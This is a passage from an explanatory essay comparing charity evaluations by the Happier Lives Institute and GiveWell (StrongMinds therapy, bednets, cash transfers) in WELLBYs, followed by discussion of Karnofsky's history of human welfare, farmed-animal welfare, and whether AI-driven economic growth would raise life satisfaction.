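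If GiveWell restored the 38% household spillover and the full duration of the effect, as HLI argued it should, its estimate would rise to about 36 WELLBYs per $1,000, half its figure for the top charities. HLI has since moved closer to GiveWell on some of the evidence. In a later analysis, it reduced its estimate of therapy's initial effect from 0.70 to 0.46 standard deviations for publication bias alone, a larger cut than GiveWell's. It also now rates the evidence on household spillovers as very low quality. However, HLI's later work supports its original position on converting mental health scores into WELLBYs. Across four datasets on therapy and cash transfers, it found that mental health scores track life satisfaction and happiness closely, and if anything slightly understate the gains.

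### Comparing therapy with bednets

A comparison with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, also requires a value for preventing a death. HLI's model assumed that a person saved from malaria would otherwise die at 20 and now lives to 70, with an average life satisfaction of 4.95. The calculation also needs a neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse than not being alive. The gain from preventing one death is then:

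(4.95 − neutral point) × 50 years

GiveWell set the neutral point at 0.5, which gives 222.5 WELLBYs per death prevented. At $3,000 per death prevented, that is 74 WELLBYs per $1,000. HLI added 2.4 for the grief that families avoid and 4 for higher incomes, for a total of about 81. This is slightly more than HLI's original estimate of 77 for StrongMinds.

A higher neutral point makes saving a life worth less, so above a certain neutral point therapy overtakes bednets. By simple arithmetic, that crossover is about 0.7 with HLI's original estimate of 77 and about 4.3 with GiveWell's estimate of 17. Disagreement about the effect of therapy therefore changes how much the philosophical question matters. With HLI's estimate, a difference of 0.2 points in the neutral point reverses the ranking. To favor therapy under GiveWell's, a donor would have to think that a life at 4.3 out of 10 is no better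 than not being alive. Uganda's national average on the similar ladder question is 3.5, so that donor would also have to regard the average Ugandan life as worse than not being alive.

The formula also assumes deprivationism, the view that death is bad because the person loses the good years they would have had. On the Epicurean view, death doesn't harm the person who dies, because nobody is left to suffer the loss. Bednets would then produce only the 6.4 WELLBYs that come from preventing grief and raising income, less than the 8 that both organisations estimated for cash transfers. On a third view, the loss matters less when someone has weak psychological ties to their future self, as a baby does, so preventing deaths in early childhood is worth less. HLI takes no position on these questions, but complained that GiveWell had used the assumptions most favourable to saving lives without pointing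 out that other reasonable views reverse the ranking.

The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) has changed its treatment of bednets more than once. Later in 2023 it named the Against Malaria Foundation a second top charity, which it no longer recommends. In 2025 Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, recalculated HLI's bednet estimate using the assumptions from HLI's more recent evaluation of Taimaka, a Nigerian charity that treats malnourished children. The estimated benefits to people who would have survived anyway rose so much that bednets came close to HLI's top charities in cost-effectiveness. HLI agreed that its assumptions should be consistent, but replied that there is almost no direct evidence on how malaria affects well-being.

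In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can decided not to rely on HLI's recommendations yet, though it called this a close call. It was concerned about the reliability of HLI's process, but thought HLI's charities might still be better than GiveWell's for donors who share HLI's outlook.

### The trial by Baird and colleagues

When Cohen wrote, GiveWell was waiting for a large trial in Uganda by Sarah Baird, Berk Özler and colleagues. According to its registration, *Using group interpersonal psychotherapy to improve the well being of adolescent girls*, the trial enrolled 1,914 girls aged 13 to 19 with symptoms of depression. The development organisation BRAC delivered the therapy under StrongMinds' supervision. The researchers released a working paper in 2024 and published the results in 2025. The immediate effects were between 0.07 and 0.16 standard deviations, and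 most results after the first follow-up were not statistically significant.

These effects are far smaller than those in HLI's original estimate. Used alone, they would put StrongMinds at 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, just below HLI's current 7.55 for cash transfers. HLI gives the trial about 20% of the weight in its estimate. The rest goes to a meta-analysis of 84 trials of psychotherapy in low- and middle-income countries and to StrongMinds' monitoring data. HLI says the trial would get about 3% if it were no more relevant than any of those 84.

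HLI has several reasons for not giving the trial more weight. The programme was a 2019 pilot, and StrongMinds had not previously worked through a partner, treated adolescents or had young people lead the groups. The leaders were inexperienced and had too little supervision. Of the girls offered therapy, 44% attended no sessions, compared with 4% in StrongMinds' usual programmes. The later follow-ups also took place during the pandemic.

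Some of these reasons have become weaker as StrongMinds has changed. Its own staff no longer deliver therapy, and it now works entirely through volunteers, government health workers, teachers and partner charities. According to its *2026 Q2 Report* (2026), StrongMinds treated 589,160 people in the first half of 2026, including at least 184,000 adolescents. A trial of adolescents in a partner's programme therefore resembles its current work more than its work in 2019. The low attendance and the pandemic are still good reasons for caution.

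The monitoring data compare clients before and after therapy without a control group, which is a problem because people often seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. In StrongMinds' own controlled but non-randomised study of 2019–2020, symptoms improved in both groups over the year, though faster and further among women who had therapy. Clients in the latest monitoring data rate their lives at 3.1 on the ladder before therapy and 7.5 a year after it, more than double Uganda's national average. A gain that large suggests some clients give the answers they think the charity wants, or use the scale differently after therapy.

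If HLI's weights work roughly as a simple average, its other evidence implies about 49 WELLBYs per $1,000. Giving the trial half of the total weight would lower the overall estimate to about 28, nearly four times the figure for cash. HLI's preference for StrongMinds over cash therefore does not depend much on the weight given to this trial, provided the other evidence is sound.

### Current estimates and falling costs

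The Happier Lives Institute now estimates that StrongMinds produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, based on a total effect of 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated and a cost of about $45 per person. A $1,000 cash transfer produces 9.2 WELLBYs and costs $1,221 to deliver, which works out to 7.55 WELLBYs per $1,000 spent.

HLI's estimate of the effect per person is now the same as the figure GiveWell reached in 2023, and 86% below HLI's original 13. HLI's total is 40 instead of 17 because of the lower cost. The two estimates may still differ in their individual steps, but the lower effect removes some implications that GiveWell had found hard to believe. On the original figures, offering therapy to 17 people did as much good as preventing a death from malaria, and one course of therapy did more good than $1,000 in cash. On the current figures, it takes about 124 courses to match one death prevented, and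 the cash transfer does five times as much good as a course of therapy, although therapy does more good per dollar because it is so much cheaper.

StrongMinds reports that its cost per person has kept falling, from $23 in 2024 to $10.55 in the first half of 2026. The table shows what the main estimates of the effect imply at different costs, and the neutral point above which therapy beats bednets on HLI's earlier bednet figures. The last two rows apply the 2026 cost to effects that HLI estimated for an earlier version of the programme.

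| Estimate of the effect | WELLBYs per person | Cost per person | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Therapy beats bednets above a neutral point of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLI, original | 13 | $170 | 77 | 0.7 |
| GiveWell, 2023 | 1.8 | $105 | 17 | 4.3 |
| HLI, current | 1.8 | $45 | 40 | 2.9 |
| Trial by Baird and colleagues alone | 0.3 | $45 | 7 | 4.9 |
| HLI, current, at the 2026 cost | 1.8 | $10.55 | 171 | Any point on the scale |
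| Trial by Baird and colleagues alone, at the 2026 cost | 0.3 | $10.55 | 29 | 3.6 |

At the 2026 cost of $10.55 per person, even the effect from the disappointing trial would make StrongMinds nearly four times as cost-effective as cash. But that cost is StrongMinds' own spending divided by the number of people treated, including those treated by its partners. It leaves out what governments and other charities spend, and some of these people might have received help without StrongMinds. In its *2025 Mid-Year Charities Update* (2025), the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) calculated that a cost of $20 would imply 90 WELLBYs per $1,000, but advised funders not to take that figure at face value. HLI asked whether StrongMinds should get credit for every client of the people it trains, and currently accounts for this with a small increase in the cost.

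At the current cost of $10.55 per person, StrongMinds would match GiveWell's figure of 70 WELLBYs for its top charities if it deserved credit for about 41% of HLI's estimated effect. GiveWell's 2023 assessment, which it still publishes, has a best guess of 25% and uses a cost ten times as high.

### HLI's other recommendations

HLI's highest estimate, once for therapy, is now for Pure Earth's campaign to remove lead from eyeliner and other cosmetics in Ghana, at about 105 WELLBYs per $1,000. The expected gain is only 0.025 WELLBYs per child, but the campaign could reach over 9 million children for about $2 million. HLI rates the evidence as low quality and lists Pure Earth as a promising charity rather than a top one. The estimate resembles Pritchett's case for growth advocacy, since both depend on multiplying a large possible benefit by an uncertain chance of changing policy. A donor who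 judges charities by reported well-being can therefore still fund policy work.

The other top charity, Friendship Bench, offers one-to-one therapy in Zimbabwe. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) estimates that it produces 49 WELLBYs per $1,000, although clients attend an average of 1.12 of the six available sessions. In autumn 2026 HLI paused its recommendation of Friendship Bench while it reassessed the charity, and expected to announce a decision by the end of November. StrongMinds remains a top charity.

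HLI also wrote a chapter for the 2025 *World Happiness Report* that compared 24 charity evaluations by four evaluators. Its main result was a roughly thousandfold difference between the best charities and typical ones in rich countries (Happier Lives Institute, 2025). Members of the public surveyed by HLI guessed that the difference was threefold. In its current list, HLI estimates that Guide Dogs UK produces 0.02 WELLBYs per $1,000, about 2,000 times fewer than StrongMinds. Errors of the size that HLI and GiveWell argued over would not close that gap, but they could reorder the charities at the top of the list.

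### The new StrongMinds trial

A trial under way in Uganda should replace several of the disputed guesses with measurements. *Evaluating the Effects of StrongMinds Community-Based Group Interpersonal Therapy on Depression* (Naisanga, McManus and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that assigns 50 villages to six weeks of therapy and 50 to an information session and a referral to a nurse. The research organisation IDinsight leads the evaluation. According to the trial's registration (Atuhumuza and colleagues, 2026), 1,213 people have enrolled and the trial will end in May 2027.

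The researchers will measure life satisfaction directly, using the ladder question, and interview up to two other members of each household. These data could inform the conversion from depression scores and the estimate of household spillovers, which together made up more than half of GiveWell's reduction. The trial is less likely to settle how long the benefits last, because the final planned follow-up is at six months and later ones depend on early results and funding. The group leaders must also have experience and good ratings, so they may be better than the average leader in such a fast-growing programme.

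StrongMinds ran a pilot with about 200 women and girls in 2025. Three months after therapy, the treated group averaged 5.33 on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, compared with 10.96 in the control group. On the ladder, the averages were 6.70 and 4.11. These are large effects, but StrongMinds' own researchers conducted the pilot. They also used it to test ways to discourage participants from giving the answers they think researchers want, and the full trial will use the improved methods.

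HLI says it would seriously reconsider its recommendation if the new trial found effects as small as those Baird and colleagues found. The trial can reliably detect an effect of about 0.30 standard deviations, roughly two to four times as large as theirs. It could therefore easily miss a small benefit that might still be worth paying for at $10 or $20 per person.

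## Karnofsky's history of human welfare and growth driven by AI

The surveys behind the Easterlin paradox cover a few decades. A commenter on Plant's 2022 talk thought this was far too short a period to judge economic growth, and suggested comparing life today with life hundreds or thousands of years ago, using measures such as infant mortality where no surveys exist.

Holden Karnofsky had made that comparison the year before. He co-founded GiveWell, later ran Open Philanthropy, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. In his 2021 series *Has Life Gotten Better?*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asked whether life tends to improve as people gain knowledge and wealth, or whether it improved only during one short and unusual period. The usual evidence starts too late to answer this. He counted 73 charts in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that makes the case for progress, and only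 six begin before 1700.

### The industrial era

Karnofsky relied on data collected using the same rules for different periods. He made little use of diaries and historians' descriptions, because he thought readers would find in them whatever they already believed. He listed 16 aspects of quality of life, from hunger and violence to friendship and meaning, and looked for long-run trends in each. Most of his data came from the website Our World in Data.

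In the instalment on the last two centuries, also titled *Has life gotten better?*, most of the trends are good. Extreme poverty has fallen since 1820 and child mortality since 1800, while people have become taller, longer-lived and more literate. But suicide rates have hardly changed since 1950, obesity has risen since 1975, and deaths from drug use have risen since 1990. Karnofsky found no good data on job satisfaction or meaning. He concluded that life has improved for humans, especially in countries that are now rich, but not for animals.

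Self-reported well-being is only one of the 16 items. Karnofsky did not want to reduce a good life to happiness, partly because philosophers disagree about whether happiness is all that matters and the data are so limited. He noted that life satisfaction in Europe has risen since 1973 and that richer countries report more of it, but both facts are compatible with the Easterlin paradox. His conclusion therefore rests mainly on health, nutrition and education, so someone who cares only about reported well-being could accept all his data and still doubt the value of growth.

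One commenter on the series took roughly that position. They wanted to know how good an ordinary day felt in each period, and warned that people misjudge other lives by focusing on what is easiest to picture.

Karnofsky also drew a chart of average quality of life over the past 300,000 years. He built it mostly from the logarithm of world income per head, and so assumed that income improves lives. The chart therefore can't help settle the argument about growth. The separate trends in health and nutrition are better evidence, though many things besides income changed over the same two centuries.

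Another reader thought Karnofsky had been too generous in describing the trends in poverty and hunger as "impressive, consistent improvement". About 85% of the world's population lives on less than $30 a day, and in most countries that share has barely moved since 1981. In many parts of Africa and Southeast Asia, adults born in the 1980s and 1990s are shorter than those born 10 to 20 years earlier. The reader also complained that the evidence of falling violence came mainly from Europe, while conflicts between non-state groups have multiplied since 2010. The point about $30 a day does little to weaken Karnofsky's claim, because he was describing poverty near subsistence, which has fallen greatly. The point about height is more serious because he uses height as a proxy for nutrition, so by his own measure the improvement has not been consistent in some of the countries that matter most to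 global health donors.

### Hunter-gatherers and early farmers

Karnofsky judged life before farming from archaeological remains and studies of recent foraging societies, although nobody knows how closely those societies resemble prehistoric ones. *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* rejects the idea of a lost paradise. About 20% of children in the foraging societies died before their first birthday and 35% before they were 15, compared with fewer than 1% before 15 in rich countries today. Men averaged under 5 feet 3 inches in six of the seven groups with data on men's height, compared with 5 feet 9 inches for American men.

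Violence was probably more common too, though the figures vary widely. Three nomadic groups had 42 to 330 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 7 to 35 for the world today. Claims that foragers had plenty of leisure depend on what counts as work. A famous estimate that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa worked 12 to 19 hours a week counted only the search for food. Adding cooking, toolmaking and childcare brings the total to well over 40. According to Nautilus, the most rigorous recent research puts the working week in non-industrial societies at 46 to 54 hours.

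Karnofsky had found no systematic data on forager happiness until a reader sent him a 2020 survey of 145 Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. They averaged 5.83 on a 7-point happiness scale, higher than a Polish comparison group and every other society in the paper's table. In *Hunter-gatherer happiness* he doubts that further research would confirm the result, since it comes from one society whose members may have understood the questions differently. He also calls for many more such surveys, because he thinks the finding would be hugely important if it were repeated.

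A study quoted in Hot Air's *It Turns Out If You Live in a Society Without Money* (2024) points the same way as the Hadza survey. In this study of people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering, many groups with very low incomes reported life satisfaction similar to that of wealthy countries. The doubt about how people understand the questions remains, but it applies to other surveys as well. Someone who had run surveys in Rwanda and Uganda reported that people often misunderstood hypothetical questions, gave inconsistent answers or refused to rate their happiness. The ladder question, which StrongMinds uses in Uganda, is hypothetical. A researcher who dismisses the Hadza result on these grounds should also put less trust in comparisons between rich and poor countries.

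Karnofsky thinks life probably got worse when farming spread, from about 10,000 BCE. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* he argues that settled societies had more hierarchy, more slavery and perhaps twice as many violent deaths, with no clear gain in height or child survival. There is very little data on the next eleven thousand years. From about 1300, European records show falling homicide rates, but wars and atrocities may have offset this improvement.

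Incomes rose somewhat during the first part of that long period, while child mortality and height seem to have stayed flat. Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that people were becoming richer and more powerful without becoming better off. But the rise in income was too small to be a good test of whether growth makes people better off. On the figures he cites, income per head grew by less than 15% in all of history before 500 BCE, or about a fifth of a doubling. Even at 0.5 points of life satisfaction per doubling, the highest of the usual estimates, that would add only 0.1 points.

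Karnofsky says several findings could change his mind. If the lowest estimates of prehistoric life expectancy, around 20 years, were right, health may have improved slowly through most of history, and he would be more confident that further progress will help. If more surveys found foragers to be happier, he might decide that technology has done more harm than good.

### Farmed animals

Karnofsky left animals out of his charts, but he calls factory farming "a massive negative development" that complicates any claim of progress. In September 2023 Kyle Fish tried to include them in a forum post titled *Net global welfare may be negative and declining*. For each species, Fish multiplied three numbers:

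total welfare = population × welfare range × average position in that range

The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst experiences an animal can have, with the human range set at 1. The position runs from −1, the worst possible state, to 1, the best. Fish put humans at 0.6 in 2021, up from 0.4 in 1961, partly on the basis of Karnofsky's collection of trends. For chickens, Fish used a range of 0.332 and a position of −0.5. The world had more than four chickens on farms for every person, so in units of one human population the two totals are roughly:

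Humans: 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

Chickens: 4 × 0.332 × −0.5 = −0.66

With these inputs, the negative welfare of chickens alone cancels out all human welfare, even before fish and shrimp are counted. Fish's estimate of total welfare across all species was positive until about 1980 and has since fallen at an increasing rate.

One commenter called the inputs essentially made up. Another argued that the people who estimate welfare ranges already care unusually strongly about animals, and that global welfare would be positive and rising with the weights most people would choose. A third replied with a survey in which most Belgian adults thought a bird's welfare range equals a human's. Fish also left out wild animals, which might outweigh everything else. The level of total welfare is therefore unknown. But chickens only slightly outnumbered people in 1961, so if their lives on farms are bad at all,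 the harm has grown several times over since then, whatever the exact weights.

Fish thinks industrialisation produced both the human gains and the growth of intensive farming. A donor who funds economic growth in a poor country may therefore also increase factory farming. Fish wants evaluators to estimate such effects, and worries that faster progress could make the present trend permanent.

### Speeding progress up or steering it

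Karnofsky interrupted his series in November 2021 to explain why the history matters for donors. *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* compares the world to a ship. Rowing means making the ship move faster by advancing science, technology and growth. Steering means anticipating where it is going and choosing a better destination. Anchoring means resisting change. Equity covers redistribution, charity and other work for disadvantaged people. Mutiny means overthrowing the whole system. In these terms, the 2020 post asked donors to move money from equity to rowing.

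His best argument for rowing is that it has gone well for two centuries, and he expects it to keep helping for at least the next few decades. He also thinks much of that progress would have been hard without civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid. But he doesn't think the record is good enough to assume that rowing will always help, and he would approach a dramatic acceleration "with caution rather than excitement".

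Steering has a much weaker record. Karnofsky names communism as an embarrassing example, and knows of hardly any cases where people foresaw a development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully changed its course. He favours steering anyway because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are easier to foresee than the great changes of the past, though this judgement has much less history behind it than his case for rowing.

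Karnofsky's best-known essays, the "most important century" series, are about the acceleration that concerns him. His *About (+highlights)* page summarises their argument that advanced AI could dramatically speed up science and technology, and so make this century the most important in human history.

### The case for explosive growth

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson judged that AI could plausibly bring about explosive growth this century. He defined this as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. His argument starts from the idea that new technology depends on researchers. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The cycle weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems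 and the cycle would resume.

A more recent forum post, *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, adds numbers to the argument. Each year, human research capacity grows by about 5%, while the number of AI researchers that available technology could support has been growing 25-fold. The post argues that once AI matches human researchers, explosive economic growth would follow even if the number of AI researchers only quadrupled each year. This conclusion depends on research being the main limit on the economy. A thousand times as many researchers would not produce a thousand times as much output if they had to wait for experiments, factories or permits.

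Forecasters mostly expect growth far below Davidson's threshold. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7% in standard long-run forecasts. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about growth in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026). The median expert expected 5% in advanced economies and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

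### Why longtermists put other things first

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. A commenter on Plant's talk argued for growth on longtermist grounds, because its effects compound. But compounding can't continue forever if there are physical limits to what an economy can produce. In that case, faster growth only makes a rich future arrive sooner, while a catastrophe could prevent it altogether. Plant warned in the talk that faster growth might raise the risk of catastrophe by bringing unsafe AI sooner.

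Some economists now share the concern. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jakub Growiec (2026) describes once studying growth on the principle of "the more, the better". Growiec now studies both AI's huge potential for growth and the risk that AI takes control or causes human extinction.

Longtermists want to secure more than survival. In their 2025 *Better Futures* essays, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a civilisation could survive and still fall far short of its potential. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and would then achieve 10% of the best possible future, the expected value is 8% of the best outcome. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, whereas making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The example shows how much could be at stake, but not whether anyone knows how to improve such a distant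 future. Karnofsky found the same weakness in the record of steering.

MacAskill applies this thinking to the movement itself in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He wants effective altruists to help the transition to a society with AGI go well by working on problems such as the concentration of power, AI-driven persuasion and the welfare of AI systems themselves. This work aims to influence who controls the new wealth and how it is used, rather than to raise output.

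### Whether AI-driven growth would make people more satisfied

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted life satisfaction. The world average on Gallup's 0 to 10 ladder was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in over a decade. Most groups of forecasters expected it to reach only about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, whether AI advances slowly or rapidly. Forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly changed the average, and some feared a "crisis in human purpose". The panel was largely extending the same flat trend in Gallup scores, so its forecasts are not independent evidence for the Easterlin paradox.

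The same panel thought American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month, though a minority of heavy users pulls that average up. The panel still evidently thinks people can value a technology highly without reporting better lives because of it.

A rough calculation shows what much faster growth would do if the existing estimates still applied. It is an illustration, and none of the authors above makes it. Suppose income per head grows by 10% a year for 20 years instead of 2%. The number of extra doublings is:

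20 × log₂(1.10 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 2.2

People would be about 4.5 times as rich as they otherwise would have been. The table shows the extra doublings multiplied by the two full-cycle estimates from Easterlin and O'Connor's data, 0.07 and 0.17 points per doubling, and by the 0.5 points from comparing countries at one time. It also includes the panel's 5% and Davidson's 30% for comparison.

| Annual growth for 20 years, instead of 2% | Extra income doublings | Gain at 0.07 points per doubling | Gain at 0.17 | Gain at 0.5 |
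|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

At 10% growth, the gain could be too small for most people to notice or about as large as the gap between a life rated 5 and one rated 6. Even the smallest estimated gain would be worth about 1.2 billion WELLBYs a year if all 8 billion people gained that much. But the true effect could be zero, because the margins of error around the two lower estimates include zero.

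The calculation assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. If instead everyone started with the same income and a tenth of the population received all the extra money, that tenth would gain about 5.2 doublings each, but the average across the population would be only 0.5. The gain in satisfaction would shrink to between 0.04 and 0.26 points. The panel's forecasts suggest the gains will be uneven between countries too. The panel expected rapid AI progress to more than double growth in advanced economies but to leave developing economies close to the 6% they averaged in the 2000s. Some respondents thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of the usual route out of poverty. Most of the extra growth would then go to the countries where Oparina and colleagues found no significant link between growth and satisfaction.

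People may also lose their jobs, which matters for more than income. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post-AGI World?*, the economist Betsey Stevenson treats income and meaning as separate questions. She has long argued that richer countries are happier, but thinks the effect of AI will depend on whether societies can share income fairly once human skills earn less. Tyler Cowen, whose case for growth Plant had set out to answer, also discussed meaning in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind.

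Health could matter more than any of the gains in the 10% row except the largest. The panel expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. At a life satisfaction of 6 and GiveWell's neutral point of 0.5, ten extra years are worth 55 WELLBYs per person. An extra 0.15 points of life satisfaction throughout an 85-year life is worth about 13 WELLBYs, and an extra 0.37 points about 31. Average life satisfaction leaves out the benefit of longer lives, because it doesn't rise when people live longer at the same level. AI could therefore do a great deal of good without raising the average, as long as the added years are worth living.

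The estimates may not apply at such speeds. They come mostly from countries growing by a few per cent a year, where people have decades to get used to each doubling. At 10% growth a doubling takes about seven years. People might adapt less and gain more from the money, or the upheaval might make them worse off. Easterlin attributes the fall in life satisfaction during China's boom to the loss of social support, which the government only later began to restore. At 30% growth people would be 128 times as rich as otherwise, and under the highest estimate the world average would rise from 5.44 to almost 9, above any country's average today.
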